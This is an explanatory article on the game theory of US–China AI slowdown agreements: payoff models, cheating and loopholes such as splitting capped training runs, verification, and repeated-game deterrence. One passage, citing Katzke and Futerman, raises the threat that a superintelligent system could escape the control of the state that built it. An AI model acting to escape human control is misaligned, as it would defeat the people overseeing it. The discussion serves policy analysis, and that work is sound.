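# When mutual agreements to slow AI hold and when they break: incentives to defect, monitoring and stability

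## What a mutual AI slowdown would be, and what counts as breaking it

In a mutual AI slowdown, rival AI developers, or the states that host them, each limit how fast they advance on condition that the others do the same. Their slowdown agreement could range from a mild speed limit to a full pause. It applies to the frontier, meaning the most capable AI systems at a given time and the work that advances them, so a hospital could keep using last year's software to read scans. Supporters mostly fear that AI systems are improving faster than people are learning to control them, or that one actor will gain a decisive advantage, a lead so large that rivals can no longer reverse its effects. But a party that holds back while its rivals press on may end up worse off than with no agreement.

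The parties to a slowdown could be companies or states. A handful of companies do most frontier work, and leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers made public commitments in September 2026, which experts discussed in the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026). The most important states would be the United States and China, where most of those companies are based. If governments made the agreement, companies would still have to change what they do.

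### What the parties could limit

The easiest thing to define is a single training run, the long computation in which a model learns from data. Its size is measured in arithmetic operations. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training passes 10^25 operations. A slowdown agreement might forbid runs above a set number of operations, but that number is only a proxy for capability. If researchers halve the operations needed for the same result each year, then after three years a developer who keeps to an unchanged cap can train a model that would have needed eight times the cap at the start. A fixed cap therefore slows progress without stopping it, and parties who wanted to prevent capability from rising would have to keep lowering the cap.

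They could instead limit compute as a whole, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI systems. This would also restrain work made up of many experiments that are each too small to breach a cap on single runs, but it would restrict ordinary commercial use of AI, which runs on much the same chips.

A narrower agreement would limit only automated AI research, the use of AI systems to design and test their successors. Many people worry about this more than anything else on the list, because each improvement could speed up the next. But it is hard to define, since an engineer who lets a model write the code for an experiment is already automating a small part of the research. Violations would also be hard to spot, because from the outside a data centre running automated researchers looks much like one running chatbots.

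Limits on deployment (release to customers, or use in a particular setting such as weapons) are the most visible but do the least to slow frontier development, because a developer can comply fully while training stronger systems for its own use.

A slowdown is harder to verify than a full pause on frontier training because it still allows some large training runs. During a pause, any large run is a breach, so an inspector who finds one has little left to prove. During a slowdown, the inspector also has to work out whether the run is within the limit, and a party can hide forbidden work among permitted work. But the parties give up less under a slowdown, which probably makes it easier to sign and less tempting to leave. A pause also forces them to agree early on what would justify starting again.

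### Complying and racing as a game

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A game consists of players, the options open to each, and a payoff for each player in every outcome. The payoff is a number for how good the outcome is for that player, counting everything that matters to it, including profit, military strength and the chance of a catastrophe that harms everyone. A mutual slowdown can be modeled as a game with two players, A and B, each of which either complies with the limits or races.

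| | B complies | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | Both hold back. Each gets C. | B breaks out while A holds back. A gets S, B gets T. |
| **A races** | A breaks out while B holds back. A gets T, B gets S. | Both race. Each gets R. |

(Textbooks often give the letter R to the reward for cooperating, which is C in this table.)

A does not know what B will do, so it compares its payoffs in each column. If B complies, A compares C with T. If B races, A compares S with R. If T is greater than C and R is greater than S, racing gives A more whatever B does, which makes it what game theorists call a dominant strategy. B faces the same comparison, so both race and each gets R. If C is also greater than R, both would have preferred to comply together, and the game is the prisoner's dilemma, with the ordering T > C > R > S.

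An equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no party would gain by changing only its own choice. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, the only equilibrium is for both parties to race, and signing an agreement changes that only if it changes the payoffs. An agreement is self-enforcing when each party prefers to keep it, given what the others will do, without a higher authority to compel it. In the table, this means that complying together is an equilibrium, which requires C to be at least as large as T. That could be the case if an unanswered breakout carried a serious risk of disaster for the party that achieved it. Even then, racing together is also an equilibrium as long as R is greater than S, because each party would rather race than be the only one holding back. A party that would prefer to comply together may therefore still race if it doubts that the other will comply.

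The table assumes that both parties choose once, at the same moment, and T is the payoff from a breakout that goes unanswered. Real parties would choose repeatedly, and one that discovered cheating could resume its own work. The cheater would then get a short head start followed by something like R, or less if there were also penalties. So an agreement can hold even if T is larger than C, but much depends on whether the complying side would discover cheating soon enough to matter. The payoffs may also differ between the parties. A leading company would value a freeze very differently from one two years behind it.

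### Cheating, leaving, loopholes and outsiders

Defection means breaking the agreed limits, whether secretly or openly. Most people think of the secret kind, in which a government or company claims to comply while training a forbidden model in an undeclared data centre, or in a declared one under a false description. The aim is T, but not every secret breach achieves it, since the others may notice or the gain may be too small to change anything. Breakout is narrower and means that one party advances beyond the limits and the others fail to respond in time.

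A party can also leave. Treaties commonly contain an exit clause with a notice period (three months for the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty), and a state that uses the clause has broken no promise. The notice gives its rivals time to restart their own programmes, so withdrawal tends to lead to R, not T. The exception is a party that prepared while still in the agreement, for instance by stockpiling chips that the terms did not cover. Three months' notice is also less useful where the technology moves quickly. A party that openly breaks the agreement without using the exit clause has still defected, but the others get much the same warning.

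Loopholes are harder to classify. Under a cap of 10^26 operations per training run, a developer could train a model with nine-tenths of that amount, stop, and then begin a "new" run of the same size from the finished model. Together the runs use 1.8 times the cap, but each complies with the rule as written. The developer gains part of what a cheat would gain, and its rivals, who can't point to a clear breach, can tolerate the loophole, copy it or try to renegotiate the definition of a run. If they all copy it, the cap no longer limits them as intended, even though no one has defected.

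An actor that never signed the agreement cannot break it, however fast it advances. It may still be a free rider, an actor that benefits from others' restraint without restraining itself. A free rider shares in whatever safety the slowdown provides while gaining ground on the signatories. An outsider catching up can give a signatory as good a reason to quit as cheating by another member, though the remedies differ. Signatories can accuse a cheat of violating the terms, but they have to persuade an outsider to join or limit its access to chips.

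### Who could compel the parties

No court can force a great power to keep such an agreement. The International Court of Justice hears disputes between states only where they have accepted its jurisdiction, and it has no police to enforce its rulings. If a state ignores a judgment, the UN Charter lets the winning side go to the Security Council, where the United States and China each hold a veto. In 1986 the court ruled against the United States over its support for rebels in Nicaragua, and the United States vetoed the Council resolution that called for compliance. In 2016 an arbitral tribunal ruled against China over the South China Sea, and China declared the award void. Other countries can still punish a violation with tariffs or chip controls, but they will do so only if it suits them.

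Within its own borders, a state can license data centres, send inspectors, fine a company more than it stood to gain, and jail executives who lie. These powers let it change companies' payoffs directly, so a national slowdown does not have to be self-enforcing among the firms it covers, and an international one has to be self-enforcing only between governments. This assumes that each government wants to use its powers. A government that quietly tolerates a breach by a national champion gets much of the benefit of cheating and keeps some deniability, because a foreign government that sees the forbidden training run may not be able to tell whether the first government allowed it or supervised the company poorly.

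### Where matters stand in December 2026

The United States and China have no slowdown agreement. Researchers have drafted treaty texts for one, but neither government has adopted any. The two governments have held talks on AI intermittently. Officials first met on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans must stay in control of nuclear weapons (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026, in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, a Tsinghua University collection). The Geneva meeting achieved little. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign-policy specialists who wanted export controls lifted.

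Donald Trump and Xi revived the idea in Beijing in May 2026. Afterwards, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a protocol to keep AI models away from non-state actors, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). Both governments can pursue that goal without slowing down. China counts a September session, held during a round of trade talks, as the first, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication under* (2026).

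Xi's state visit to Washington later that month produced the two commitments now in place. The governments established a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI, and agreed to set up a communication channel for incidents. The White House fact sheet does not define an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*), and nobody has said what each side would have to notify the other about (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Neither commitment limits training, compute, research or deployment, so neither country would break them by speeding up its AI development. A working channel might help a later slowdown agreement by giving each side a quick way to ask about suspicious activity, but the governments agreed to it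 for emergencies, not for checking on each other.

Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the next round of talks would be in November. On 10 November Bessent said the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and maintain human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later the talks were still due, and public statements did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). Neither government appears to have announced since then that the talks took place or what came of them.

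Trump and Xi discussed AI on 19 November, at an Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Their hour-long meeting also covered farm exports and Iran, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC both sides saw value in "minimum guardrails" but had not gone into what "minimum" meant. Three days earlier, his government had tightened China's access to advanced chips. The two men were further apart in public, where Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

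Bessent announced the most definite result the next day. He said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without a person involved. This limits how AI is used, so a country could honour it while developing more advanced AI at full speed. Bessent said the understanding had nothing to do with competition, and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A government that believes this has little reason to accept a limit that might let China catch up. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

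## How payoffs decide whether restraint can hold

The problems a slowdown agreement faces depend on how the parties rank four outcomes: both complying (C), racing while the other holds back (T), both racing (R) and holding back while the other races (S). The prisoner's dilemma is one possible ranking. Some others make restraint much easier, and one makes it hopeless. Modest shifts in what a government wants or fears can change its ranking.

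### Where the payoffs come from

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) builds each country's payoff from the value it places on surviving, the extra value it places on strategic control (roughly, the power to set terms for its rival), and the costs of racing or pausing. A catastrophe destroys both values, but the country still bears the costs.

| Input | Meaning | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
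| Y | Value of surviving, apart from control | 1 |
| Z | Extra value of full control | 4 |
| χ | A country's share of control if both comply or both race | 1/2 |
| p0, p1, p2 | Chance of catastrophe when neither, one or both race | 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 |
| c | Cost of racing | 0.8 |
| d | Cost of pausing | 0.2 |

A country that breaks out gets all of the control and its rival gets none. The payoffs are therefore:

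- Both comply: C = (1 − p0)(Y + χZ) − d = 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5
- Unanswered breakout: T = (1 − p1)(Y + Z) − c = 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2
- Both race: R = (1 − p2)(Y + χZ) − c = 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0
- Holding back alone: S = (1 − p1)Y − d = 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

Gan chose these numbers to illustrate the model rather than estimating them, and the values of Y and Z are not based on evidence. The numbers still help show which beliefs the result depends on.

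The order is T > C > R > S, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. A country gains 0.7 by breaking out if its rival complies, and 0.4 by joining in if its rival races. Both countries therefore race and get 1.0 each, when they would have had 2.5 each if both complied. Of the 1.5 that each loses, 0.9 comes from extra catastrophe risk and 0.6 from the extra cost of racing.

### Four games from the same formulas

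Changing one input at a time, and leaving the rest at the baseline, gives three other games.

| Change | C | T | R | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.50 | 3.20 | 1.00 | 0.60 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| p1 = 0.38 | 2.50 | 2.30 | 1.00 | 0.42 | Stag hunt |
| Z = 2.3 | 1.74 | 1.84 | 0.49 | 0.60 | Chicken |
| Z = 1.5 | 1.38 | 1.20 | 0.25 | 0.60 | Harmony (restraint is dominant) |

In the prisoner's dilemma, trust alone does not secure cooperation, because each side would gain by cheating even on a partner it trusted completely. Gan finds that monitoring can deter cheating as long as each country's monitoring costs do not exceed its gains from cooperating.

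The stag hunt takes its name from Rousseau's story about hunters who can bring down a stag together or catch a hare alone. In this version, a breakout by one country is nearly as likely to end in catastrophe (38%) as a race between two (40%). The payoff from breaking out alone (T) falls below the payoff from complying together (C) once the risk from a lone breakout (p1) passes 0.34. It is then an equilibrium for both countries to comply, but also for both to race. The agreement therefore has to provide assurance, which in principle requires no penalties, only enough inspection for each side to feel confident that the other is holding back. How confident they need to be depends on the payoffs.

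With Z at 2.3, the game is Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other, each hoping that the other will swerve. A country still gains by racing if its rival holds back, but if its rival is already racing, it does better to hold back. Joining in would double the risk of catastrophe in return for a half share of something it wants only moderately. If each country makes a definite choice, the only stable outcomes are therefore the two in which one races and the other holds back. Each would prefer to be the one racing, so each has a reason to look committed to it, perhaps by starting work on new data centres before the talks begin. A threat to resume racing if the other side cheats is not credible, because carrying it out would leave the injured side worse off, so negotiators would need a penalty that the injured side would want to carry out.

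A greater shared danger can also produce chicken, so fear will not necessarily bring the parties together. At the baseline, raising p2 above 0.53 is enough. In the simulated scenario that accompanies Gan's game, a full-speed race by both countries carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. Setting p2 to 0.8 lowers R to −0.2, which is lower than S could be, and Gan concludes that the leading country would rather keep waiting than answer a breakout.

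With Z at 1.5, a country prefers to hold back no matter what its rival does. An agreement would mostly record what both sides would do anyway, though it could still keep them from misreading each other.

The baseline result therefore depends a good deal on how ambitious countries are. At Gan's risks and costs, the prisoner's dilemma appears only when a country values full control at more than about 2.7 times survival without it. The threshold is that high largely because Gan assumes racing costs 0.6 more than pausing, and it falls to about 0.7 if the two cost the same. Frontier developers sell what they build, so a government might well see racing as cheaper.

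### The argument that superintelligence is a trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to artificial superintelligence (ASI, AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks) is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. They start from two beliefs that motivate the case for an American race. One is that ASI would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. The other is that states are rational, well informed and chiefly concerned with their own survival. They do not defend either belief, but argue that anyone who holds both should fear racing.

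Racing to build artificial superintelligence (ASI) risks war, because a nuclear power that sees a rival close to neutralising its deterrent has a motive to attack the rival's data centres before the project is finished. The racing state could avoid attack if its rivals did not understand what ASI would do, but then there would be no race to win. It could try to keep the project secret, but that is hard at this scale. Its rivals might also hold off attacking because they expected to win themselves, but that implies a race so close that nobody has time for safety.

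Loss of control is another danger. A system able to defeat a great power's armed forces could also defeat those of the state that built it. ASI would probably give a decisive advantage only if its capabilities jumped very quickly, since a slow rise would let rivals keep up or intervene. But a quick jump would leave little time to work out how to control the system.

Even a controlled ASI would be dangerous at home. The few people in charge of it would have the same advantage over their own country as over other countries, so the United States might lose the democracy it was racing to protect.

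In Gan's terms, war and loss of control raise p1, and the threat of a coup lowers Z for everyone in the government except the people controlling the AI. All three reduce T. Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs are 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for holding back alone. (Their printed table matches their text only if the column player's payoff is read first.) With payoffs like these, a state would cheat only if it thought the other was cheating. They infer that an agreement could hold with far from perfect verification and little enforcement.

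But one of their examples shows how much still depends on what each side expects. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of an ASI it builds, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. Suppose it also considers a Chinese ASI just as bad as losing control. The United States will then build the ASI, even though it knows this may end human civilisation.

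### Where other models put the switch

Several other models also switch between a prisoner's dilemma and a game in which restraint can hold, but under different conditions. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND report, models two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and a faster one that neglects safety. One of them always ends up with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can replace human thinking in most economic and military work, so the choice is closer to a slowdown than to a full pause. The first country to reach AGI receives a payoff of A and the other receives B. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first from one half to 1 − x. If either or both accelerate, both countries' payoffs fall by c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c.

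Suppose first place is worth 10, second place is worth 2, and accelerating alone raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 75%. Accelerating then gains the country a quarter of the difference between first and second place, or 2, so restraint can hold only if the shared harm from accelerating is larger than 2. The temptation to accelerate depends on the gap between first and second place, so it shrinks if the loser can adopt the winner's technology and do well out of it.

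A philosophy teacher's post on the forum LessWrong, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), uses a simpler test. It assumes that a mutual pause is worth 0 to each side, winning the race is worth W, and a catastrophe is worth −D. A country that builds alone causes a catastrophe with probability q and otherwise wins safely. Restraint is better when the expected loss from catastrophe, qD, exceeds the expected gain from winning, (1 − q)W, which happens when q is greater than W/(W + D). This threshold is 50% if D equals W, 10% if D is nine times W, and 1% if D is 99 times W.

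Chicken does not arise in the LessWrong model, and Abraham and colleagues consider it unrealistic in theirs. In both models, a second racer adds no danger. In Gan's model, a second racer raises the danger from p1 to p2, so a country may prefer not to join in. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth, and the answer affects whether a threat to resume racing is believable.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model a race to build ASI with uncertainty about what building it would take. In their model, a country that pauses develops with maximum safety, and one that races accepts a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins. For two equally capable countries in a winner-takes-all contest with fairly little uncertainty, their formulas imply that a mutual pause is stable once losing control is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. At about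 8.9 times, each country would pause even if the other raced. Doubling the uncertainty parameter lowers these thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners on safety then adds less to a country's chance of winning.

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, is more pessimistic. Root begins with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China end up sabotaging each other. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated play and the option of a preemptive strike makes the competition worse. Conditions for cooperation emerge only when Root includes cumulative existential risk. In all of these models, then, cooperation depends heavily on how dangerous the players believe AI is.

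### Whether governments believe in the danger

Katzke and Futerman assume that states are well informed, which means believing both that ASI would bring military dominance and that pursuing it is dangerous. A government can easily hold the first belief while doubting that its own engineers would lose control of ASI, or that a rival would dare to bomb its data centres. For that government, the game may still be a prisoner's dilemma.

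Roussel and colleagues see some evidence of official concern in the Biden administration's October 2023 executive order on AI safety and in the declaration that 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed at Bletchley Park the following month. By May 2024, eleven countries and the EU had agreed to form a network of AI safety institutes. Roussel and colleagues also cite expert statements and opinion polls, such as a 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 61% of Americans thought AI posed risks to humanity.

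This shows that the idea has reached governments, but it is weaker evidence of how they weigh it against winning. The polls measure public opinion, and a government can sign a declaration without giving up much. Policy has also moved the other way. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on returning to office in January 2025. Katzke and Futerman note that in 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Bessent remarked in a similar spirit in November 2026 that American laboratories need to keep their lead. In *The Selfish Moratorium* (2026), an essay based on the Roussel paper, the Leuven group concedes that investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still think the benefits of racing outweigh the downsides.

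Company leaders have been more explicit about the danger. According to the LessWrong post, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind calls it probably non-negligible. Xi Jinping has also mentioned the risk of losing control of AI, though the post's writer is unsure what to make of that. If these leaders also think catastrophe would be at least nine times as bad as winning would be good, the post's formula implies that those who put the chance above 10% are in a stag hunt. But they are still racing, so either they weigh the outcomes differently or they don't trust the others to stop.

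### Leaders who doubt catastrophe or prize control

A government that doubts the danger has less to gain from an agreement. Suppose it thinks the chance of catastrophe is 5% whatever anyone does. At Gan's other baseline values, its payoff is then 2.65 if both sides hold back (C), 3.95 if it races alone (T), 2.05 if both race (R) and 0.75 if only the other side races (S). This is still a prisoner's dilemma, but breaking out is more tempting than before, and cooperation gains the government only the 0.6 it saves by not racing. It would therefore be willing to fund much less inspection.

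A leader who prizes control may be harder to satisfy, even if they accept that the danger is real. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that governments alert enough to fear ASI would also realise that falling months behind could be permanent. He therefore expected any arms-control arrangement to be extremely unstable. The writer Hunter Ash argues that a country can build a nuclear weapon without using it, but that building ASI is the same act as using it, so a country that has held back has nothing to retaliate with. Ash thinks the chance of doom would need to be "well north of 50%" to change this.

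*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes both men and replies that Ash's figure fits only someone who thinks catastrophe would be at most as bad as winning would be good. But Gan's formulas give a similar figure for a leader who cares only about control. Complying gives this leader half the control with a 90% chance of survival, which is worth 0.45 of Z. Breaking out gives full control with probability 1 − p1. Ignoring costs, such a leader prefers to break out unless p1 is above 55%. So Ash is roughly right about leaders of this kind, and much too pessimistic about leaders who mainly want their country to survive. Personal motives could also matter. One commenter on the post suggested that a leader might see the rapid arrival of ASI as the difference between dying of old age and living more or less forever.

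Some leaders may prefer a race even to mutual restraint, an ordering of payoffs (T > R > C > S) that game theorists call deadlock. Gan's assumptions exclude it. The gain from cooperating is C − R = (p2 − p0)(Y + χZ) + c − d, which is always positive because Gan assumes that racing adds danger and costs more than pausing. But a government might think that a pause would cost it a lot in lost growth and delayed medical advances. If it puts that cost at 1.0 and again believes that the risk is 5% regardless, C is 1.85 and R is 2.05, so it would prefer a race. At Gan's baseline risks, pausing would have to cost more than 1.7 for R to exceed C.

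Deadlock also appears in the LessWrong model if losing the race is less bad than winning it is good, perhaps because the winner would share many of the loser's values. Suppose winning is worth 1, losing is worth −0.5 and catastrophe is worth −9. Two evenly matched countries would then rather race than pause as long as they put the chance of catastrophe below about 2.7%. The post puts little emphasis on this result because the threshold for a stag hunt stays the same. But the result matters a great deal for an agreement, because inspections and penalties can help countries in a prisoner's dilemma keep a deal they both want, but can't make countries in deadlock want one. Someone would first have to persuade them that the danger was greater than they thought, or that they would lose less by delaying.

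The two governments may have different payoffs. Abraham and colleagues cite evidence that the United States is more focused on developing frontier models, and China potentially more on spreading them through its economy. If that meant one country had Gan's baseline values while the other valued control at only 1.5, the less ambitious country would hold back whatever its rival did. The rival would see this, break out and receive a payoff of 3.2. An agreement that cannot deter defection will fail if even one party has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma.

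### What the current race reveals

Governments' current behaviour does not show which game they are in. Tan notes in *The Suicide Region* that the United States and China are accelerating while acknowledging that AI could cause a global catastrophe, although the standard theory of investment predicts that actors will wait when uncertainty is extreme. Tan explains this with a preemption game, in which each side moves early because letting a rival move first is dangerous. But a mutual race is an equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and deadlock, so two racing countries could be in any of them. Their response to a serious offer of mutual inspection would be better evidence, because countries in a stag hunt should welcome it, while countries in deadlock should reject it however good the inspectors are.

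Until someone makes such an offer, it seems wiser to design an agreement for the prisoner's dilemma. Monitoring and responses that deter a party tempted to cheat will usually also reassure one that fears others will cheat, whereas an agreement that relies on reassurance fails as soon as one party turns out to be tempted. But countries in a stag hunt would have to accept more inspection than they need, and might refuse to sign because of it. Designing for the prisoner's dilemma does not help with deadlock, and it helps with chicken only if the penalty for cheating is something other than a return to racing.

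## Repeated dealings and the threat to resume racing

Even in a prisoner's dilemma, the prospect of future dealings can lead a party to keep an agreement. This depends on how much the party cares about the future and whether its rivals can still hurt it later. Suppose for now that each side always learns what the other did in the previous period.

### How much the future has to matter

Take the simplest possible threat, in which each party complies until the other defects and then races for good. Game theorists call this a grim trigger. A party that keeps complying gets C in every period, while one that defects gets T once and R in every period after that. The discount factor, δ, is the weight a party puts on the next period's payoff relative to this one's. It is lower for an impatient party, and for one that thinks the dealings may end soon. Complying is at least as good as defecting when

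C/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δR/(1 − δ), which rearranges to δ ≥ (T − C)/(T − R).

The numerator is what a cheat gains in the first period, and the denominator is how far its payoff drops once the other side races too. At the baseline values, the threshold is 0.7/2.2, or about 0.32.

Treating the baseline numbers as payoffs per period is questionable. Gan built them for a single round of decisions, and repeating them implies a 10% risk of catastrophe in every period even if everyone complies. But the threshold is still about 0.32 if a catastrophe wipes out all later payoffs, because that risk lowers the value of both complying and the race that follows cheating.

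A threshold of 0.32 is easy to meet. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon, 1998) treats the length of a period as the time a state needs to detect and respond to a breach. A government that discounts the future by 10% a year would meet the threshold even if its rival took almost eleven years to respond. A leader who cared only about their own time in office might not meet it if they had a 70% chance of losing power before the response came.

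The injured side must also be willing to carry out the threat, which in this model requires R to be greater than S. Repetition doesn't remove the bad equilibrium, because if each side expects the other to race in every period, both will.

### Breakouts that nobody can punish

So far we have assumed that a side that cheats always faces punishment in the next period. That is reasonable for tariffs, since a country that raises them this year can still be retaliated against next year. But a side that breaks out of an AI agreement might gain a decisive advantage, after which the other side's return to racing would make no difference.

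Let w be the share of breakouts that are final in this sense. With probability w the cheat gets T for ever, and otherwise it gets T once and then R. The condition becomes

δ ≥ (T − C)/((1 − w)(T − R)).

The table applies it to the baseline and to the government described earlier that puts the risk of catastrophe at 5% whatever anyone does.

| Share of breakouts that are final | Discount factor needed, baseline | Discount factor needed, government that doubts the danger |
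|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | No value is enough |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | No value is enough |
| 0.7 | No value is enough | No value is enough |

At the baseline, no amount of patience sustains the agreement once w passes 0.68. The limit for the doubting government is only 0.32, so an agreement between the two would fail at that lower figure. In Gan's one-round game, a secret advance also has a 68% chance of succeeding at the point where monitoring just deters it. The 0.68 limit matches this figure because a very patient party ignores the one-period gain and compares C with a gamble between T and R, as Gan's countries do.

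Even 0.68 may be too high, because it assumes that the winner keeps paying for the race and facing its risks. If winning ended both, full control would be worth 5 per period instead of 3.2, and the limit would fall to about 0.38. I therefore expect finality to be a bigger obstacle than impatience.

### A known last round

Now suppose both sides know that the agreement ends after ten periods and that nothing depends on it afterwards. In the tenth period there is no future cooperation to protect, so both race. Since they will race in the tenth period whatever happens in the ninth, neither can secure later cooperation by slowing down in the ninth, and they race then too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier period, so both race from the first.

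An uncertain end date breaks this chain. If there is always some chance of another period, a cheat always has something to lose, and that chance becomes part of δ. Similarly, Fearon attaches little importance to last-period effects because small changes to the model, such as leaving the parties unsure of the final date, can remove them.

A pause with a scheduled end can unravel early if both sides expect to race afterwards. Under Plan A, a scenario from the AI Futures Project that Gan examines, the United States and China would pause frontier development in 2035 and restart it in 2040. If the restart had no limits, each side would have a reason to start a year early, in 2039, and expecting that of the other would give it a reason to start in 2038. If they instead moved to a shared speed limit that both still valued, cooperation would continue past 2040, and each side would still have something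 to lose by restarting early.

The contest could also end because someone builds a system that settles it. Nobody knows when that would happen, which helps the agreement hold, but δ falls as the date seems to get closer. If half of breakouts are final, even perfectly patient parties with the baseline payoffs would stop complying once they thought there was more than a 36% chance that the current period was the last.

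### A theorem about cooperation between AI developers

Young (2025), in *Who's Driving?*, offers a theorem on when developers of artificial general intelligence can keep cooperating. In each period they choose whether to cooperate, how much compute to commit and whether to share their work, which adds to a pool of knowledge that benefits everyone. The proof sketch reduces this to three payoffs: μβ for cooperating, λα for defecting and ξ for being punished. Cooperation is an equilibrium under three conditions:

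- Sharing is valuable enough: β > γ + ξ/μ, where γ is the boost that sharing gives to a developer's own progress.
- Verification is affordable: θ ≤ μβ/δ, where θ is the cost of lacking verified status.
- Punishment is credible: ξ ≥ λα/δ.

Multiplying the condition on sharing by μ shows that μβ is greater than ξ. Because δ is below 1, the condition on punishment makes ξ greater than λα. So μβ is greater than λα, which means cooperating already yields more than defecting within a single period. For example, if δ is 0.9 and defecting yields 0.9, ξ must be at least 1 and cooperating must yield more than ξ.

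The theorem therefore covers only cases with no temptation to cheat, where cooperation could last even if nobody cared about the future, so it doesn't show that repetition can overcome a prisoner's dilemma between AI developers. Young describes the punishment payoff ξ as a loss but enters it as a positive number, which makes being punished better than defecting. Changing the sign would fix this without changing the main result.

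The proof also relies on a standard result for games in which everyone sees every move and the same game repeats. But Young's audits catch only 80% of the defectors they examine. Capabilities in the model also accumulate, so a developer that defects today starts the next period further ahead, which could make a breakout final.

Young's idea about shared knowledge may still be useful. If a developer would lose more by being excluded from a common pool of knowledge than it could gain by racing, it would have no incentive to race. But members of Young's proposed consortium would share model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), which would probably speed up frontier development.

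### Tit for tat

A grim trigger ends the agreement permanently after one breach or false alarm. Tit for tat is more forgiving. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other side's previous move. A side that cheats once and then returns to compliance receives S for one round before cooperation resumes, so deterring it requires δ to be at least (T − C)/(C − S). This threshold is 0.37 at the baseline, so forgiveness raises it only slightly.

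Tit for tat became famous through two computer tournaments organised by the political scientist Robert Axelrod. *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) describes the first, whose entrants were mainly experts in game theory. Each of their 14 programs played 200 rounds against every other program, a copy of itself and a program that chose at random. In each round, a player scored 5 points for defecting alone, 3 if both cooperated, 1 if both defected and 0 for cooperating alone. Tit for tat won with an average of 504 points per match, compared with the 600 that unbroken cooperation would have scored. The grim trigger came seventh, with 473.

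*More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) reports a larger tournament, which tit for tat won again even though the 62 entrants had seen the earlier results. This time the entrants did not know how long matches would last. Axelrod drew the lengths using a 0.35% chance of ending after each move, equivalent to a discount factor of about 0.997. With the tournament's payoffs, a grim trigger needs a discount factor of only 0.5 to sustain cooperation, so the conditions strongly favored cooperation.

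Tit for tat's wins also depended on the tournament's rules and on which programs entered. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) uses the earlier tournament's scores to recalculate the winner for every way of splitting the programs into three groups, with the group winners meeting in a final. Tit for tat won only 11% of the time. Two otherwise cooperative programs that defected on the last two of the 200 moves won 55% between them. These two also came first and second when only the eight most cooperative programs played each other, while tit for tat tied for last. Both programs benefited from the game's known length, though they still cooperated for the first 198 moves.

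Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, ran the surviving code of that tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat won 63% of the runs, and a more elaborate variant by Otto Borufsen won 31%. When Knight and colleagues added 209 newer strategies, Borufsen's ranked 16th, the highest of the original entries. The top strategies cooperated with each other but exploited weaker opponents.

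A slowdown agreement would differ from these tournaments because a country that lost the first round of an AI breakout might not get another. Tit for tat can never outscore the opponent it is facing, and it loses the first round in which that opponent cheats. In a tournament, that loss leaves it at most five points behind in a match worth hundreds, and it can make up the points against other opponents.

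### What people do in experiments

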